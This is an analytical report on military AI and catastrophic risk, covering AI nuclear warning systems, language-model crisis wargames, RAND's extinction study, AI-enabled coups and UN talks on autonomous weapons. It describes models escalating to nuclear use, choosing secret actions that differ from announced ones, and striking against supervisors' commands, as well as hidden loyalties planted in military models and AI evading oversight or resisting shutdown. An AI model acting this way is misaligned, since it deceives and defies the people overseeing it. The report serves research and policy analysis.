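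Nobody can measure either number well for a new system. There has never been an all-out nuclear attack, so developers have to train and test warning software on simulations and peacetime launches. An enemy or a third party might also trick the software. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists describes research showing that it can be surprisingly easy to fool an AI system by controlling some of what it sees, such as the paint on a vehicle. Extra safeguards don't always help, because they can make a system more complex and harder to understand, as Maas and colleagues point out.

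### Less time to decide

A false alarm is more dangerous when leaders have little time to check it. AI could shorten that time even if nobody has deployed it, because governments act on what they believe their rivals can do. A government that expects a very fast attack might prepare to launch as soon as it receives a warning, instead of waiting for proof that missiles have landed. It might also let lower-ranking officers decide whether to launch.

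AI could also give leaders more time. If software assessed a warning in one minute instead of five, a president would have four more minutes to question it. AI analysis wouldn't change the missiles' flight time, which limits the total. Leaders would end up with more time only if they used the extra minutes to check the warning rather than to prepare a faster response.

### Clashes between conventional forces

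The fast clashes between autonomous forces that Aguirre fears in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care* would still need some way to become nuclear. One possibility begins with equipment that serves both conventional and nuclear forces:

1. Two rivals send autonomous vessels and aircraft into the same disputed waters.
2. One vessel misreads a manoeuvre and fires, and the other side's machines respond within seconds.
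3. A drone hunting for radars destroys one that also gives warning of nuclear attack.
4. The government that has lost the radar can't tell whether this was an accident or the start of an attack on its nuclear forces.
5. It puts those forces on alert, or uses some of them before it can lose them.

The fourth step is the most dangerous, and it depends on how each country organises its forces. China has land- and sea-based systems that can serve both nuclear and conventional purposes. Britain's nuclear command systems don't support conventional operations, so an enemy would be less likely to hit them by mistake.

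People could still stop the sequence at the last step. Bogosian argues that governments can settle the loss of a few machines more easily than the deaths of soldiers, and this also applies to the first two steps. It applies much less once a country has lost part of its nuclear warning system, even if nobody was killed.

### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Nuclear deterrence relies on second-strike capability, a state's ability to retaliate with the weapons that survive a nuclear attack. States protect some of their nuclear weapons by hiding them in submarines or on mobile land launchers. If a rival could find all the hidden weapons, it might be tempted to strike first, and their owner might be tempted to use them before losing them.

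AI could help the search by combining many weak clues from different sensors. War on the Rocks (2022) describes how machine learning, drones and large-scale data analysis might extend surveillance over long distances and into dangerous areas. Cheaper autonomous vessels could also follow submarines, and the World Economic Forum reports that the United States has experimented with boats that could track one for thousands of miles. These experiments show American interest, but not how often such a boat would find a submarine whose crew was trying to hide, or how long it could follow one.

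There are also reasons to doubt that the searcher will win. Maas and colleagues cite an argument that developers lack enough reliable images of targets such as mobile launchers to train recognition software well, and that this shortage will remain an obstacle for a long time. The side that is hiding can use AI too. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues, 2026) treats hiding and finding as a contest and advises the US military to use AI for deception, among other things. If a new coat of paint can fool recognition software, decoys might also fool it.

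An attacker attempting a disarming strike would also have to locate nearly all of its rival's nuclear weapons at once. Suppose the rival has ten hidden submarines and launchers, and the attacker has a 90 percent chance of locating each one at a given moment. If the chances are independent, the probability of locating all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. Raising that to 90 percent would require about a 99 percent chance of locating each one. In practice the chances wouldn't be fully independent, because a new sensor that revealed one submarine would probably reveal others of the same design. A breakthrough in detection could therefore be more dangerous than this calculation implies.

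An attacker would face a 65 percent chance that at least one weapon survived, which is a strong reason not to try. But the defender might find a 35 percent chance of losing its whole deterrent intolerable, and it wouldn't know the true figure. It could respond by building more weapons, or by preparing to launch on warning, which would make a false alarm more dangerous. Autonomous vessels loitering near its submarines could cause the same reaction, even if their owner had sent them only to watch.

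Missile defence could make the problem worse. Aguirre notes that very effective defences against ballistic missiles could undermine a balance that relies on the threat of mutual destruction. A state that had destroyed most of its rival's weapons might then hope to intercept the rest.

### Crisis games with people and language models

Some researchers have tried to study escalation directly by having people or language models play out a crisis. In a 2024 study, Lamparth and colleagues gave language models and national-security experts the same simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and readily changed their answers when the scenario was framed differently. But the game had no nuclear options, so it can't show which group would have been quicker to use nuclear weapons.

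Rivera and colleagues also published a study in 2024, and it did allow nuclear use. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the study tested five models, with one model playing all eight countries in each simulation. The countries had their own histories and aims, and the simulations started from a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack. Nuclear attacks were rare, but every model escalated at first in every scenario, and the researchers found no pattern for predicting when a country would escalate further.

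#### Payne's tournament

In Payne's more recent study, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

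The table gives the share of games in which each model reached three levels of escalation.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use or beyond | Threat of strategic nuclear attack or beyond | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column includes all-out wars that happened by accident. Payne had built random accidents into the game, which sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more violent one. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars happened this way, although the model had already chosen extreme actions. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so once.

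Opponents reduced their level of violence after only 25 percent of nuclear threats and attacks, and no model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering.

GPT-5.2 changed most when a game had a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline, compared with 17 percent of games without one. The deadline made defeat final if the model was still behind on the last turn, so restraint no longer offered a chance to recover later. It didn't make the model reason faster, so the result isn't evidence about leaders who have only minutes to think.

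#### Jensen's benchmark

Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, got very different results by asking single questions. They gave eight models 151 nuclear-policy scenarios, varied the country and the wording, and asked each question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, a model could choose not to escalate, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear force.

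No model chose nuclear use in more than 2 percent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose it. Threats were more common. The share of answers in which a model chose either a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. On average, the models chose one of these options 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and about 10 percent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this difference bias, since some countries' real policies threaten nuclear use earlier than others.

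The models were also inconsistent. A model's five answers to the same escalation question all matched only 43 percent of the time. For 24 percent of the questions, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked once could therefore be advised to make a nuclear threat without knowing that the model might have given milder advice if asked again.

### Why simulated choices are weak evidence about governments

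GPT-5.2 took part in both studies. It used nuclear weapons in 64 percent of Payne's games but in fewer than 2 percent of its answers to Jensen and colleagues. Part of the gap arises because a game gives a model many chances to use a weapon. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a 2 percent chance on each turn would add up to about 28 percent over a whole game. The rest of the gap probably comes from differences in the scenarios, the options and what had happened earlier in the game. Because the same model's rates differed so much between the studies, we can't use either rate to predict how often it would recommend nuclear use in a real crisis.

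Even the language a model reasons in can affect whether it recommends a nuclear strike. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) put nine models in a contest between two fictional countries, only one of which had nuclear weapons. The models faced the same history of moves, and only the language changed. Jensen and colleagues report that some of them recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Several models also refused to answer a direct question about nuclear use, but all nine took part once the researchers presented the decision as a move in an academic game. Such refusals might protect a real user, but the simulation can't measure how much because it was designed to avoid them.

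Games can also reward escalation. Payne's games had winners and losers, and the instructions described one leader as unpredictable and told some players that their opportunity might not come again. A model that behaved aggressively may have been playing its assigned role well. In the benchmark, the models had no option to negotiate conditions, consult allies or ask for more information. When Jensen and colleagues repeated some escalation questions with "None of the above" as an extra option, the models chose it 19 percent of the time.

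A model also has nothing to lose in these games. A president who orders a nuclear attack may die in the retaliation, along with family, colleagues and much of the country. Officials might object, and allies might refuse to help. Governments are more likely to use models as advisers than as presidents, so a more useful experiment would compare people who receive a model's advice with people who don't. Jensen and colleagues recommend such studies, and also want experts to answer their scenarios to provide a human baseline.

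The simulations show that a model's advice on nuclear crises can change with the wording or language of the question, or when the same question is asked again, which is a good reason not to rely on it. But they don't show that a government using such a model would become more likely to start a nuclear war.

### The case that AI probably won't cause a major war

RAND researchers Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak make the opposing case in *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't* (2025). Their six ways overlap only partly with the routes Maas and colleagues describe, because the paper covers major wars in general.

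Four of the six possible paths from AI to war would give leaders a reason to fight. AI might give a state a military or economic advantage that it wants to exploit, or lead it to attack a rival before the rival gains one. It might reduce the casualties and material losses of aggression. It might also cause so much upheaval at home that leaders seek a distraction abroad. The other two paths involve mistakes. An AI system might take military action that nobody intended, or it might give leaders false or overly aggressive advice.

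The researchers consider all six unlikely to trigger a major war directly. Leaders usually try to manage crises instead of escalating them, and nuclear weapons discourage aggression. Institutions, human oversight and crisis procedures reduce the risk further. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* also argues that AI won't start a nuclear war anytime soon.

Their argument usefully corrects accounts in which a faulty drone leads directly to a nuclear exchange. After machines clash, governments still have to decide how to respond, and they have often chosen not to escalate. A military advantage also isn't enough to make an attack worthwhile if the victim can still retaliate with nuclear weapons.

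Past restraint is good evidence about AI that leaves nuclear forces and decisions much as they are, but weaker evidence about AI that changes them, because those changes could damage the restraints themselves. Deterrence is less reassuring if AI makes the nuclear weapons it depends on easier to find. Human oversight is also less reassuring if the people responsible have only minutes to judge a warning from software they have learned to trust.

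"Unlikely" can also cover a wide range of probabilities. A 1 percent risk over several decades would be consistent with the RAND researchers' conclusion, but it would still matter a great deal if a billion people could die.

### Comparing lives saved with lives at risk

Aguirre's case that autonomous weapons would cost more lives than they saved rests on a calculation of expected deaths. If a nuclear war would kill *D* people, its existing probability is *p*, and the weapons raise that probability by a fraction *r*, then

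extra expected deaths = *D* × *p* × *r*.

He assumes that a large nuclear war would kill 1 to 7 billion people in its first year, that the probability of such a war over the next few decades is 0.5 to 20 percent, and that this probability would increase by 10 percent in relative terms. For example, a probability of 5 percent would rise to 5.5 percent.

By contrast, Bogosian estimates that automation could prevent a quarter of war deaths for thirty years, or 87,000 × 0.25 × 30 = 652,500 deaths. The table compares this with Aguirre's figures, using the highest and lowest values in each of his ranges.

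| Deaths in a nuclear war | Existing probability | Extra expected deaths from a 10% increase | Relative increase that would cancel Bogosian's saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.5% | 500,000 | 13% |
| 1 billion | 20% | 20 million | 0.33% |
| 7 billion | 0.5% | 3.5 million | 1.9% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 140 million | 0.05% |

Aguirre's conclusion holds in three of the four rows, usually by a wide margin. It fails in the first, where automation would save about 150,000 more lives than the added nuclear risk would take. So even if we accept his 10 percent, the conclusion doesn't follow from every combination of his own figures.

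The existing probability isn't needed to find the break-even point. Dividing the lives saved by the deaths in a nuclear war gives the rise in probability that would cancel the saving:

652,500 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 0.00065, or about 0.065 percentage points.

This is roughly a 1 in 1,500 chance over thirty years. If the war killed 7 billion people, a rise of about 0.009 percentage points would be enough.

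The number of deaths is uncertain. Maas and colleagues cite an estimate that the American war plan of 1962 would have killed 285 million people in the countries it targeted. That would put the break-even rise at 0.23 percentage points, without counting deaths from a global famine. Another estimate they cite is that smoke from only 100 nuclear explosions could reduce American and Chinese harvests of corn and wheat by about 20 to 40 percent in the first five years and put up to two billion people at risk of starvation. Scientists still dispute these climate models, but the break-even rise is very small under all these estimates.

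Nobody has measured how much AI weapons raise the probability of nuclear war, or shown that they raise it at all. Aguirre's 10 percent is an assumption. The existing probability is also uncertain, with Aguirre's low and high estimates 19.5 percentage points apart. The break-even rise for a war that kills a billion people is 0.065 points, 1/300 of that gap, and no foreseeable study could detect so small a change amid that much uncertainty.

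Conversely, if better warning software lowered the probability of such a war by 0.065 points, it would save as many lives in expectation as Bogosian hopes to save by automating ordinary wars. The effect on nuclear risk, whether harmful or beneficial, could thus easily outweigh everything else in the comparison, and simulations of language models can't establish which it is.

The benefit and the nuclear risk also come partly from different technologies. The benefit Bogosian describes comes from replacing soldiers with machines, whereas much of the risk comes from AI used for surveillance, warning systems, cyberattacks and advice to leaders. A state could automate its infantry without using AI to track its rival's submarines, or do the reverse. A fair test of autonomous weapons would count only the nuclear risk those weapons add, which may be much smaller than the risk from military AI as a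 whole.

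## Whether AI weapons could end humanity or make a tyranny permanent

A nuclear war that killed a billion people would be an existential disaster only if the survivors never recovered. AI weapons could cause an existential disaster by helping to kill everyone, or by putting humanity under a power that nobody could ever remove. Extinction would require reaching people on every isolated island and in every mountain village, while a tyrant, or a machine whose goals require only obedience, could leave most people alive.

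### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

In May 2025 RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, in which a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician tried to work out how AI could wipe out humanity. They started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed, and a single convincing scenario would refute it. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the team asked whether an AI could cause human extinction, not whether it would try. They did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

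The team first considered nuclear weapons. Nine countries together have more than 12,000 warheads, and the researchers concluded that some people would most likely survive even if an AI launched them all. Even attacks on the places with the most fuel to burn would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland. This result matters most of the three to a debate about weapons, because nuclear war is the disaster Aguirre and Ruhl most fear from military AI.

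The researchers were less sure about engineered pathogens and could not rule out extinction, though it would be hard to cause. By their arithmetic, a disease that killed 99.99 percent of about 8.2 billion people would leave some 820,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than 5,000, the disease would have to kill more than 99.9999 percent. Some communities would also isolate themselves, and an AI trying to cause extinction would have to find them.

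Survival may still be harder than the arithmetic makes it look. If 99.99 percent of people died, a city of a million would have about 100 survivors, without a power grid or a food supply, and they might have trouble finding anyone else. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the study's warning that a much smaller population would be far more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe. The researchers also accepted that a capable attacker might combine several methods.

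Their third scenario was malicious geoengineering, or deliberately altering the climate to cause harm. They thought ordinary global warming would not cause extinction, because people could move as far as the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and a few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic the world makes each year, could leave nowhere habitable. The researchers called this a true extinction threat that could falsify their hypothesis. They were unsure what AI would contribute, since people could make the gases without it. A very capable AI might help hide such a large industrial project, which would probably be the hardest part.

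### What an AI would need

Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would fail to cause extinction by any of these methods unless it had all of the following:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the necessary physical systems, such as missile launchers or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough
- the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it.

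None of the scenarios could happen by accident, and Vermeer calls each of them immensely challenging. He still thinks someone could plausibly create an AI with all four attributes, perhaps without meaning to. *Extinction of the human species* similarly concludes that extinction may seem unlikely but nobody can rule it out.

A government that put an AI in command of its forces would give the AI part of the second item on the list. Weapons would help little with the others, though an army of robots could search for isolated survivors, and robots able to repair machinery might keep the AI running. On RAND's account, autonomous weapons would therefore be more useful for completing an extinction than for starting one.

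Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which found that current AI systems can't cause humanity to lose control. To do so, they would have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting attempts to shut them down. Axios adds that AI agents have recently acted autonomously and maliciously, so the finding is about the systems' capabilities rather than their behaviour.

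### Control comes before extinction

The Existential Risk Observatory replied to RAND in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It objected that a superintelligence would have no reason to limit itself to the three methods, and that RAND's researchers were trying to predict the plans of something vastly smarter than themselves. One commenter answered that even a rogue AI would have limited tools, and that a critic should start by describing a strategy RAND had missed.

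The objection is correct, because a search through known methods can't put an upper limit on the danger from unknown ones. But it applies to any study, however thorough, and nobody can test the claim that a superintelligence would think of a new method.

The Observatory's stronger objection is that conquerors seldom kill everyone, because they only need to make resistance look hopeless. In 1940, the Netherlands surrendered after German bombers destroyed much of Rotterdam and killed 1,150 people, about 0.01 percent of the country's nine million. An AI might likewise take control after killing relatively few people, perhaps with the help of propaganda and hired workers. It could then cause extinction by any method and at any speed, if that were still its goal.

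The commenter defended RAND, complaining that this unfairly changed the standard because the team had deliberately studied only ways to kill everyone. That is fair to the study, but permanent rule by an AI would be existential even if extinction was never its goal. Such an AI could rely on human maintainers at first, because it could order people to keep it running.

Weapons also matter much more on this route. The Dutch surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam because the German army could clearly keep destroying their cities, and an AI would need some comparable threat. The occupation that followed wasn't permanent, because armies from outside the country ended it five years later. If an AI controlled every country, there would be no outside army to end its rule, but it would first have to gain that control while other governments could still fight it.

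### Rulers and the soldiers they need

Human rulers might use AI weapons to the same end. Anyone who wants to suppress a revolt needs soldiers and police willing to do it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) identifies two resulting checks on governments. A government can't antagonise its security forces too much, or harm too many people in the communities they come from, because the forces might overthrow it or let others do so. Soldiers and police can also refuse particular orders. Automation weakens both checks, and AI surveillance might let a state predict protests and stop them before they put any pressure on it.

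A ruler who needs fewer people to carry out a crackdown has fewer chances to be refused. Suppose a crackdown fails if any one of 50 units refuses to take part, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of refusing. The chance that all of them obey is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 percent. If machines did most of the work and only five units had to cooperate, the chance would be 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent. This calculation is a simplification, because real refusals aren't independent (soldiers watch what others do) and many crackdowns succeed despite some desertions.

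In March 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described an extreme case. Soldiers can question unlawful commands, he said, but one leader might theoretically control an army of 10 million autonomous drones, according to Business Today's *Misused AI could let a single leader control a 10-million drone army* (2026). Ukraine's wartime production suggests that a large state could make that many, but the leader would still need people to charge, repair, arm and transport them, and those people could refuse orders just as soldiers can. This check would disappear only as machines took over their work too, so the number of people needed to keep the weapons running matters more than whether the weapons choose their own targets.

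An army of AI weapons may end up obeying someone other than its expected commander. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how a dictator could build a totally loyal force of drones and robots, but also how people at the companies that make such a force could insert hidden instructions. A foreign enemy might also use a cyberattack to take command of the force, rather than just disable it.

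### Bogosian's case for worrying about domestic power

Bogosian argued in 2019 that control of the weapons in a domestic power struggle was a more important and more neglected issue than accidents. In recent power struggles, soldiers who broke with their governments had helped the revolutions that began in Armenia and Sudan in 2018, and the police and the army had made President Evo Morales of Bolivia step down in 2019. Machines built to obey the leader blindly would not have helped the revolutions or forced Morales out.

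Even so, he found only weak reasons to expect autonomous weapons to make revolutions harder. Rebels might obtain their own AI, and they usually rely on political and tactical methods that don't require matching the army's firepower. Research on counterinsurgency suggested that putting troops in armoured vehicles had alienated local people, and robots might do the same. Automation could also leave a ruler with fewer people for other tasks. For example, an automatic air-defence gun would replace a crew who could also guard the presidential palace against demonstrators.

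He also thought that making revolts harder would not always be bad, since some revolts make a country worse. He expected fewer massacres by governments, partly because the people who carried out the worst ones had rarely objected to their orders. If he is right that they rarely objected, the chance of refusal in the calculation above is often far below 10 percent, and replacing the soldiers would remove a check that had barely worked.

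The benefits and harms would probably fall on different countries. A commenter argued that weak but decent governments couldn't afford enough of these weapons, while tyrannies faced more rebellions and so had more use for them. Bogosian didn't accept all of this, but he conceded that liberal states were less likely to use autonomous weapons for policing, so the gain in stability would go disproportionately to bad regimes. He had already acknowledged a small but serious risk of extreme autocracy. That risk matters most here because an existential outcome would come from the worst case, not the average one.

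### From a coup to permanent rule

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar developed the worry much further in their April 2025 report, *AI-enabled coups*. They consider AI that surpasses top human experts in fields critical for seizing power, such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. They argue that the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects, and that even established democracies are at risk.

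Davidson and his co-authors describe three sources of danger. Leaders could openly make AI systems loyal to themselves instead of to the law or an institution. Someone could build in a secret loyalty that is hard to detect, so that an army's systems seem normal until the coup. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is much better at planning and hacking than anything their opponents can use, which, like a secret loyalty, would not show in an organisation chart.

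A successful coup in one country would be terrible but not existential. To threaten humanity's whole future, the new ruler would have to subdue every other power, including states with nuclear weapons. The regime would also have to outlive its founder, and dictators' successors often quarrel or reform. An AI administration that kept enforcing a dead ruler's instructions might prevent such quarrels and reforms, but no government has ever had one.

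*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) gives reasons to doubt that the regime would last even that long. Autonomous agents could break the law, act seditiously and undermine the state that deployed them, and a government can't motivate or punish software as it can an official. AI would also displace workers, so the regime would have more disaffected citizens just as it came to rely on machines it didn't fully control. This is a good argument that a human dictatorship wouldn't last forever, but if the machines brought the ruler down, control might pass to them and not to the public.

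### Replacing the soldier's refusal

Governments that automate their forces could try to build weapons that refuse unlawful orders, as human soldiers might. Bogosian's rule that autonomous weapons must never target their own country's people is a simple version of this. He thought Americans might demand such safeguards but that autocrats, whose people would need them most, could leave them out.

It would also be hard to put into practice. Ukraine is fighting a war on its own territory, so it couldn't accept weapons that refused to operate at home. A weapon would have to tell citizens from invaders, but cameras can't detect nationality. If the rule instead required orders to be lawful, a leader planning a coup could declare an emergency first to make the orders look legal.

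No one can reliably confirm beforehand that a machine would refuse. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, note that methods for examining the inside of a neural network don't yet give conclusive evidence that all AI experts would accept. Disobedience is also a safeguard only if the machine disobeys the right orders, and Fujimoto and Benz cite simulations in which language models launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's commands.

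Companies' own rules for their AI don't necessarily cover military models. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) points out that Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should behave, applies to the general-access models. A model for the military wouldn't necessarily be trained on it. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, lists swarms of fully autonomous weapons among four technologies that autocracies could use to oppress their citizens, though he grants that the swarms also have legitimate uses in defending democracy.

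Distributed control looks more promising, because it doesn't require a machine to make legal judgements. Separate commands could run separate parts of the force on software from different suppliers, and a domestic deployment could require approval from a court or the legislature. A plotter would again need many people's cooperation. However, these checks would slow the force's response, and commanders value speed most in the kind of crisis that a plotter might invent.

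Rival institutions also need capable AI of their own. Project Glasswing, which Anthropic announced with its Claude Mythos Preview model, gave outside partners early access to find and fix weaknesses in important software. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?* argues that this helps against coups, because some routes to power depend on defenders being slower than attackers. But a single company chose the partners, and *The coup that arrived early* warns that institutions meant to prevent these dangers may inadvertently reproduce them. It goes too far in suggesting that the coup report now describes the present, since a company with a restricted model doesn't command an army.

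Fear of a coup could even increase the danger. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* imagined leaders responding by appointing their own allies to supervise AI companies, so that if anyone seized power, it would be their side. The commenter offered this only as something to consider, but a government might realistically use the warning this way.

### Comparing extinction and subjugation

Subjugation seems more likely than extinction. Many people have wanted absolute power, but hardly anyone wants to kill all of humanity, and RAND's researchers found that extinction by the three methods they studied would require that intention. Subjugation would also require far less destructive capability. However, we can be much surer that extinction would be permanent. People living under a tyranny may one day regain their freedom, so most tyrannies that AI weapons could support would be catastrophic but not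 existential.

Which precautions make sense depends partly on how much worse an AI takeover would be than a human one. The coup report's supporters argue that coups deserve attention even if a human takeover is only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover, because so few people work on them. One commenter objected that this reasoning could make a coup look like an improvement. Suppose an AI takeover would destroy all the value of the future, a coup would destroy 10 percent of it, and the chance of an AI takeover is 20 percent. If a coup eliminated that chance by ending the race to build AI, the expected loss would fall from 20 percent to 10 percent.

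The conclusion depends on the coup actually preventing an AI takeover. Another commenter on *AI-enabled coups* thought it would do the opposite, because plotters would have to trust AI to seize power for them and couldn't easily use people to keep it under control. If the attempt carried a 30 percent chance of a takeover by the AI, the expected loss would be

0.3 × 100% + 0.7 × 10% = 37%.

That is nearly twice the original 20 percent. The probabilities and the one-tenth are invented. Davidson has suggested that rule by one person might be worse than rule by AI, which is possible, since people willing to stage a coup are unlikely to rule gently. But the commenter's mechanism is plausible, so the two dangers can't be traded against each other as if they were separate.

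### What each view relies on

| View | Main route to existential harm | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| More intelligent weapons end in loss of control | A superintelligence takes power, then kills people or rules them permanently | It would need physical power and the ability to hide its plans |
| The danger comes before superintelligence | Escalation to nuclear war | RAND expects enough people to survive |
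| Weapons AI can keep improving safely | Seizure of power at home, which Bogosian treats as an unlikely extreme | The government that runs the safeguards may be the one misusing the weapons |
| Only certain uses must be ruled out | War between great powers, in Ruhl's version | Limits on war may not cover repression in peacetime |

Given RAND's result, Aguirre's argument shows an existential risk only if the survivors of a nuclear war would never rebuild, or if a later disaster would kill them all.

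The ICRC's proposal doesn't depend on any existential danger, and it rests on the laws of war, which apply to armed conflict, not to police facing a crowd. Still, its ban on weapons that target people would deprive a would-be tyrant of the most useful kind, since a drone that only attacks tanks is of little help against demonstrators.

Evidence about machines that maintain themselves would change the estimate for extinction most. RAND's researchers expected the infrastructure AI depends on to shut down once enough people had died, The Sociable reports. Robots that could run power stations and make replacement computers without human help would remove that obstacle. A wider study that again found no new methods would lower the estimate, as would monitoring good enough to catch large-scale production of the most dangerous gases.

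To judge the risk of subjugation, it would help to know how many people an automated force needs per thousand weapons, and how quickly that number is falling. Historians could compare crackdowns in which soldiers refused orders with similar ones in which they obeyed, to find out how often refusal decided the result. Engineers could test whether secret loyalties can be detected. One team would plant a hidden loyalty in some copies of a military model and leave others clean, and a second team would try to tell them apart. If the second team did no better than chance, no government could be confident about whom its own weapons would obey.

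## Whether states can agree on limits for autonomous weapons

Most governments want international rules on autonomous weapons, but several of the countries that build advanced versions refuse binding limits. On 29 October 2026, 163 states voted in a committee of the UN General Assembly to call for negotiations on an instrument, a diplomatic term for a text that may or may not be a treaty. Three weeks later, delegates at a conference in Geneva argued through the night over whether to use the word "negotiate", then left it out.

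### From informal meetings to agreed elements

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a framework to which states add a separate protocol for each kind of weapon. Its members began discussing autonomous weapons at informal meetings in 2014 and set up a Group of Governmental Experts in 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2023 they asked the group to draft elements of an instrument, without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The group met formally for 30 days on this task over three years and adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

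日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026) summarises the elements, which describe a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and attack targets without an operator stepping in. A system doesn't count if the people planning or carrying out the attack decide on the specific target and the timing. This definition would probably exclude most of Ukraine's AI-guided drones, because a pilot picks the target shortly before the strike, but it would include the Russian drone that struck Zaporizhzhia.

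Under the elements, states should:

- keep these weapons under a responsible human chain of command
- limit the types of target, and the scale, duration and area of an operation
- make it possible to stop or disable a weapon where feasible
- guard against biased data and against operators trusting the machine too much.

Responsibility for using a weapon always stays with people.

Governments disagreed about how much they had achieved. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week, records the French delegate saying that the report confirmed the two-tier approach of prohibiting some weapons and regulating others. The Austrian delegate complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. The ICRC, whose assessment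 was closer to Austria's, said the experts had confirmed general principles of humanitarian law but hadn't agreed on what to prohibit or restrict. They left out a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a widely supported ban on unpredictable ones.

The report is therefore useful mainly as a shared vocabulary. After years of disagreement about what an autonomous weapon is, governments now have a description that Russia, the United States and Austria all accept. But a state could follow every element of the report and still field a weapon that seeks out and attacks people, as long as it judged the weapon lawful.

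### Who wanted what in Geneva

The October resolution called on the CCW's members to move to negotiations. Nine states, including China, abstained, and the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against it. The Seventh Review Conference, which opened on 16 November, had to decide whether to act on that call.

Fewer countries supported a binding agreement than the vote suggests. Farge (2026) put the number at around 100 in the Reuters story *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*. The resolution asked for an instrument, and a state could support that without wanting it to be binding. Some countries that vote in the General Assembly also don't belong to the CCW.

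Governments brought very different plans to the conference, which 日本時事新聞 compared with the outcome:

| Plan | What the experts would produce | Deadline | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
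| Compromise proposal in a conference document | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| Adopted decision | An instrument whose legal nature remains open | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

The seven countries argued that negotiators should settle the remaining disagreements while drafting a treaty, instead of discussing them again first. Their plan resembled the request by Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol.

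The United States, which maintains that existing law is enough, argued for a non-binding text because governments could apply it immediately, without waiting for parliaments to ratify it, and could revise it as technology and military practice changed. These are real advantages, since a ban drafted around the drones of 2026 might fit those of 2036 poorly, but being easy to revise would also make the text easy to weaken.

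Russia was less willing to accept any new text. At the September meeting, its delegate said that there was no convincing argument for preventive restrictions, that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war, and that each state should decide for itself what form human control takes. Russia wanted the expert group to remain a forum for discussion.

### The mandate

The conference closed after 4 a.m. on 21 November, a few hours late. 日本時事新聞 reports that, under the UN's final document, the expert group will draw up an instrument by consensus, leaving open what kind of instrument it will be. The instrument is to set out how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and how states should implement it. The experts will also consider whether that law needs to be codified or developed further.

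The group will first meet on 1–5 March 2027 and again from 30 August to 3 September. In 2028 it will report to the CCW's members and recommend a legal form for the text, including whether states should adopt it as a binding protocol. The conference's president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, said the text could also combine binding and non-binding parts, according to Yeni Şafak's *Cenevre'de ölümcül otonom silahlar için mutabakat sağlandı*.

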